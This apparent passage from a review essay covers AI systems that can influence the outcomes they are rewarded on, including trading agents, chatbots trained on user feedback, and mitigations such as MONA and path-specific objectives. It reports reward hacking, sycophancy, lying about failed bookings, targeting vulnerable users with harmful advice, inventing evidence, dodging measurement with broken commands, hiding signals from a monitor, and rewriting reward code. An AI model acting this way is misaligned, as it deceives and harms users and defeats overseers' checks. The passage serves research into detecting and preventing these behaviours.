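Later research has mostly built on Perdomo and colleagues' framework, and Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on the subject. Hudson's artificial environment, in which models learned to steer a decision, is closer to Krueger and colleagues' tests. None of the language-model studies described above tested whether training on live outcomes teaches a model to influence those outcomes.

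### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that developers hide some of an AI system's answers at random and score only those. A newspaper that publishes a model's forecasts about a festival might hide one in ten until the festival is over. Nobody can read a hidden forecast in time for it to affect ticket sales, so the model gains nothing by distorting it. The model also has no advance information about which forecasts will stay hidden, so the scoring gives it no incentive to treat the published ones differently. Training on past questions has the same advantage, because nobody could have read those forecasts before the event.

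The drawback is that the model learns to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Suppose a festival has a 36 percent chance of selling out if the newspaper publishes nothing. The best hidden forecast is 36 percent, but publishing it raises the chance to 38.8 percent. The gap could be very large for a disease outbreak, although officials may find it useful to know what would happen without a warning. Boeken and colleagues address the gap with conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each response.

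Hiding answers also wastes most of the data, since the newspaper gets only one score from every ten festivals. It doesn't stop an agent that can post messages or place trades from affecting the event directly. Published forecasts could also change later events whose forecasts are hidden, much as Krueger and colleagues' learners made their next turn easier.

### AI agents that trade

A trading agent's orders affect the market directly, so it doesn't need readers. If developers trained an agent on its live profits, it could meet all three conditions. The published evidence from 2026 mostly concerns agents not trained this way.

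Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi between 12 January and 9 March. Each model lost between 16 and 30.8 percent of its starting capital. The models also traded on Polymarket from February and lost an average of 1.1 percent there. On Kalshi, weather contracts made up at least 71 percent of each model's settled positions, though the models could also bet on what Trump would say and which shows would lead Netflix's rankings.

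The agents could search the web, keep notes and trade, but they had no tools for contacting a speaker or interfering with a thermometer. Zhang and colleagues did not train the agents on their results, but each agent's instructions included a summary of its recent wins and losses, so it could in principle have repeated a tactic that had worked.

Zhang and colleagues state that the positions were too small to influence prices materially, but they did not test this. Their claim is plausible for busy weather contracts. However, each agent could put up to 15 percent of its account into one market, which was $1,500 at the start. An order that size would have been large in the Todd contract, which had only $2,000 outstanding before the suspicious buying began.

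Many small agents could also move a price together. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents, all running the same model, that traded 12 small cryptocurrencies with their users' money for 21 days. Such agents may react to the same news in the same way, so capping each account wouldn't necessarily limit their combined effect.

In other studies, AI agents do not trade on public markets. *Foresight Arena* (2026) presents a test that scores AI forecasts on Polymarket questions without letting the agents trade there. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents traded with each other on a private platform.

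No known published study shows an AI agent changing the outcome of a prediction contract. This is weak evidence that agents wouldn't do it, because the agents studied had few ways to try. Researchers could learn more by giving agents a simulated market and a way to affect the events it covers, training some on their profits and others on past questions, and comparing how often each group interferes.

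## Reward models trained on outcomes the system can affect

A chatbot can affect its own reward if its developer trains it on what users do after reading its replies. The developer can count it as success when people tap a heart, keep chatting or buy something, and the chatbot's reply is one of the main causes of those actions.

### How a tap becomes a reward

Meta did this with the heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the steps:

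1. The researchers collected a million replies, each with the conversation before it and a record of whether the user had tapped the heart. Users do this for only about 0.1 percent of replies, so the researchers added examples until hearts made up 10 percent of the data.
2. They trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart.
3. The chatbot wrote several replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the best one more likely. Other reward models, trained on paid reviewers' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety.
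4. Meta gave different versions to randomly chosen users and counted the hearts.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that a chatbot trained to collect hearts serves people better.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But nobody had trained those versions to score highly on it. When Meta did so, hearts increased and other things got worse:

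| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often tap the heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

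### Where a reply can reach the score

A reply can influence the person whose behaviour is measured, as a link in a chat window prompted Brian Armstrong to recite the words that traders had bet on. It can also change the measurement without improving what the measurement is meant to track, as false streams did with Spotify's chart. Or it can influence whoever judges the result, as gamblers tried to do when they threatened Emanuel Fabian.

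The user who receives a reply also judges it and records that judgment with a thumbs-up. In most of the market cases, someone else could check the recorded result against what happened. But often only the user can tell whether a reply helped, and a user who received a confident wrong answer may not know either.

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, described how it trains its Composer model on the reactions of live users, with a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those attempts from being measured.

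Suppose a model gains 1 point when the user is satisfied and loses 1 point when the user is dissatisfied. On a task with a 30 percent chance of success, it averages −0.4 points if it tries, so it scores better by issuing a broken command, which earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

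Training on live users brought benefits too. In a comparison of Composer versions, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as people type, learned to make 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer.

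Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done will complain. Their argument is convincing when a model writes code that doesn't run, but less convincing when it flatters users, who may enjoy it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

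The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the causes, so the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy but have not been shown to be its only cause.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The company has since said it will block a release over sycophancy even when users rate the model well.

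### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to harm real people, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it to produce more of the replies that got a thumbs-up and fewer of those that got a thumbs-down.

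In one task, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and it learned to encourage them. In another, the booking system failed when the model tried to book a ticket. The user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and harmfully encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The descriptions presented susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the result also held without such an explicit clue.

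This would be hard to spot. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible and approve of good advice 30 percent of the time and harmful encouragement 90 percent of the time, while other users approve of good advice 80 percent of the time. Giving everyone good advice gets 79 percent approval. Giving the susceptible users harmful encouragement instead raises that to 80.2 percent, so a developer who watched the average would see a slight improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 percent of users.

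The study shows that this training can produce targeting, but not how often it would do so with real people. The users in the study were other language models, set up to reward the bad behaviour. Similar training also made larger models more harmful, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

Two later studies rewarded success at persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. In one, the share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The two exceptions were the other model's social media posts, where the share with disinformation fell from 7.8 percent to 6.6 or 5.5 percent, depending on the training method. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of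 925 comparisons, so what it learned from simulated customers carried over to real people to some extent.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had a model play the prosecutor in historical criminal cases from London's Old Bailey. The model received a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for increasing a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a sceptical juror who started at 10 percent, the smaller of two models raised that belief by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The reward depended only on how far the juror's belief moved, so an invented witness was rewarded as much as an equally persuasive sound argument.

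### A second measure, or a later one

Meta has direct evidence that a second measure can expose a false gain. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They compared the versions using two reward models, one trained on conversations with ordinary users and the other on conversations with internal testers.

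Version 12 gave the better reply 70.7 percent of the time according to the first reward model, but only 43.7 percent according to the second. In a seven-day test with real users, one of the two main measures of engagement hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9 percent. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or any win rate above 65 percent, as a warning. Engagement rose again in later versions.

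This is only one case, and both reward models were built to predict what users find engaging. They could show that a version was less engaging than it seemed, but not that engagement was bad for someone. OpenAI also had several measures, but they weren't independent and all missed the same problem.

Measuring the outcome later should catch some deception. In the booking experiment, for example, the user would withdraw the thumbs-up on reaching the airport without a ticket. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The statement reported no results from that change, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict.

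For now, the case for delayed or averaged rewards rests mostly on an imperfect analogy with markets. Averaging protected the Bitcoin contracts because a trader had to keep spending to hold the price up. But a person who has adopted a new belief or habit may keep it even if the system that caused it does nothing more.

### Judges and penalties

Williams and colleagues tested an outside judge by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task it also led the model being trained to switch from lying about the ticket to talking users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data.

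A penalty worked better for Wei and colleagues. For each type of forbidden tactic the model used, such as inventing evidence or impersonating an authority, they subtracted 0.3 from its reward. A tactic then increased the total reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. Forbidden tactics fell by 55 to 57 percent, and by 61 to 72 percent when the model was first trained on clean examples written by a stronger model.

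The penalised models were less persuasive than those trained without a penalty. The reduction in forbidden tactics may also be smaller than measured, because the same AI model played the juror, identified the tactics during training and counted them afterwards. Any tactic it failed to recognise would have been neither penalised nor counted.

The trained model could still influence both judges, because each read text it had written. An exchange can move a dispute away from a reporter who is receiving threats, but a developer has more trouble finding a judge who can assess a system without ever seeing its output.

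### Leaving a route out of the reward

Another approach is to stop rewarding a system for influencing certain things. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be, like a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the system had not influenced the delicate thing.

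Suppose a video service shows someone one video a week for two weeks, and its reward is the expected number of clicks. The viewer clicks on cooking videos 50 percent of the time and conspiracy videos 30 percent of the time, but showing one conspiracy video would raise the second figure to 80 percent. Ordinary training would favor showing conspiracy videos both weeks, because that yields 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 expected clicks, compared with 1.0 for cooking videos. A path-specific objective calculates the score as if the viewer's tastes stayed at their original values, so two conspiracy videos would score only 0.6.

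The paper gives an asset's market price as another example of something delicate, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal. A trading agent trained this way would get no credit for a late purchase of Bitcoin that helped its contracts win.

The evidence comes from small simulations. In one, an agent could take a long route to an ice cream for 1 point, or push a bystander into a river to clear a shortcut worth 10. Ordinary training favoured pushing, while the path-specific objective favoured the long route. Another was the news simulation in which Krueger and colleagues had found that selection speeds up changes in users' interests. The path-specific objective slowed those changes without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop them. Even random recommendations changed the simulated users' interests, because the users came to like whatever they saw.

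The main limit of the approach is that it removes the reward for changing people but doesn't prevent changes that happen anyway. The developer also has to estimate what would have happened without the system, which is much easier in a simulation than with real viewers.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting, before a recommender is released, how it would change people's preferences. The recommender's designers have to decide what range of changes is safe, and the method directly penalises changes outside it. In simulations, penalised recommenders stayed much closer to that range.

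### Approval before the outcome

Some systems can reach the score through a sequence of steps that look harmless one at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. In ordinary training, an action gets credit for

reward now + expected later rewards.

Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it gets credit for

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be.

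The overseer makes that estimate without seeing the outcome, so an action that secretly sets up a later cheat gets no extra reward when the cheat succeeds.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, its programs did worse on its own tests but better on separate tests that it couldn't influence.

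In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only the summaries. It was supposed to ignore nationality, although the researchers had made nationality perfectly predict the right answer. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and the monitor missed it. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

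But the cheating returned when the researchers based the approval on what happened after each summary. The remedy therefore has no equivalent in prediction markets, where a contract has to pay on what happened.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as an example. MONA alone would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering users or Meta's chatbot from saying "bye". Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, because it can prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

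Having a person approve every step would be expensive, so *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a trained model as the overseer. The task was a simple game in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice, much as someone might interfere with a weather sensor. In the original experiment, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with a perfect overseer. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. Heath used far less training than the original experiment. An agent that rarely finishes the job has had little chance to cheat, so the result is limited evidence about whether a trained overseer is safe.

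An AI system could also alter the program that calculates its reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. The models sometimes rewrote their own reward code, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1 percent of the time, under conditions that may not arise naturally, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it.

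### How a trained model differs from a trader

A trader who heats a thermometer knows that their contracts pay more if the reading rises, but a model may learn a tactic only because similar outputs scored well. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term "behavioral deception" for misleading outputs that come from a model's training or design rather than from the pursuit of a goal.

Wei and colleagues found evidence of this in their prosecutors. They asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true. As training went on, the models became more likely to accept the same false claims, so some of the inventions were probably mistakes rather than lies. But lack of knowledge wasn't the whole explanation, because some models correctly listed the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning before using them. Training a model to recognise inventions almost perfectly also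 did little to reduce its use of forbidden tactics.

A model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of its intent. The therapy models in Williams and colleagues' study nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, but this justification may not have produced the advice.

Developers can check whether a model has an incentive to influence an outcome without determining what the model intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its formal definition, a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the system's decision to its reward. For example, a user's mood lies on such a path when the reward is a thumbs-up. Developers can use these paths to identify outcomes a system might learn to influence, but they need other evidence to determine whether it has learned to do so.

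The difference also affects enforcement. A fine can deter a trader who has only heard about it, whereas a penalty changes a model's learned behavior only if it is part of the training. Investigators of a suspicious contract can look for someone who bought just before the result changed, but a chatbot makes no such purchase. Users also lack the financial motive to investigate that Caleb Davies had when he studied Spotify's figures with money at stake, and a flattered user has little reason to complain.

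### Wanted and unwanted influence

Traders are not supposed to change the result, but many AI systems are built to change outcomes. An AI tutor should raise test scores, and a program for smokers should help them quit, so a rule against all influence on outcomes would make both useless.

The tutor can raise pupils' scores without improving their learning, so the two need to be distinguished. Suppose pupils who use it average 75 on its own quizzes, while similar pupils without it average 60. Both groups then take a new exam, written by someone else, that the tutor has never seen. If the averages are 72 and 60, most of the gain is real. If they are 61 and 60, the tutor has mostly prepared pupils for its own quizzes or given away the answers. Assigning pupils to the two groups at random makes the comparison much stronger.

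An independent exam helps little when the system's job is to change someone's mind, because a lie can change it as much as a good argument can. The developer then has to check how the system persuaded the person. Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 31 acceptable strategies and 11 unacceptable ones. Logical argument was one of the acceptable strategies associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so a ban on lies and threats would still leave effective ways to persuade.

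What the person asked for also matters. Someone who asks a chatbot for help to stop smoking has agreed to let it influence their smoking, but not to become dependent on it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt made a similar distinction in their news simulation. They let the recommender gain loyal users by serving them well, but did not reward it for changing users' interests.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the result is useful for a booking or a piece of code. Their approval is weaker evidence when the system may have changed their values, because they could approve as a result of that change. A developer could instead ask people beforehand what they want help with, then compare their later views with those of similar people who didn't use the system. The comparison would show how much the system had changed their views, but people may still disagree about whether the change was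 good.
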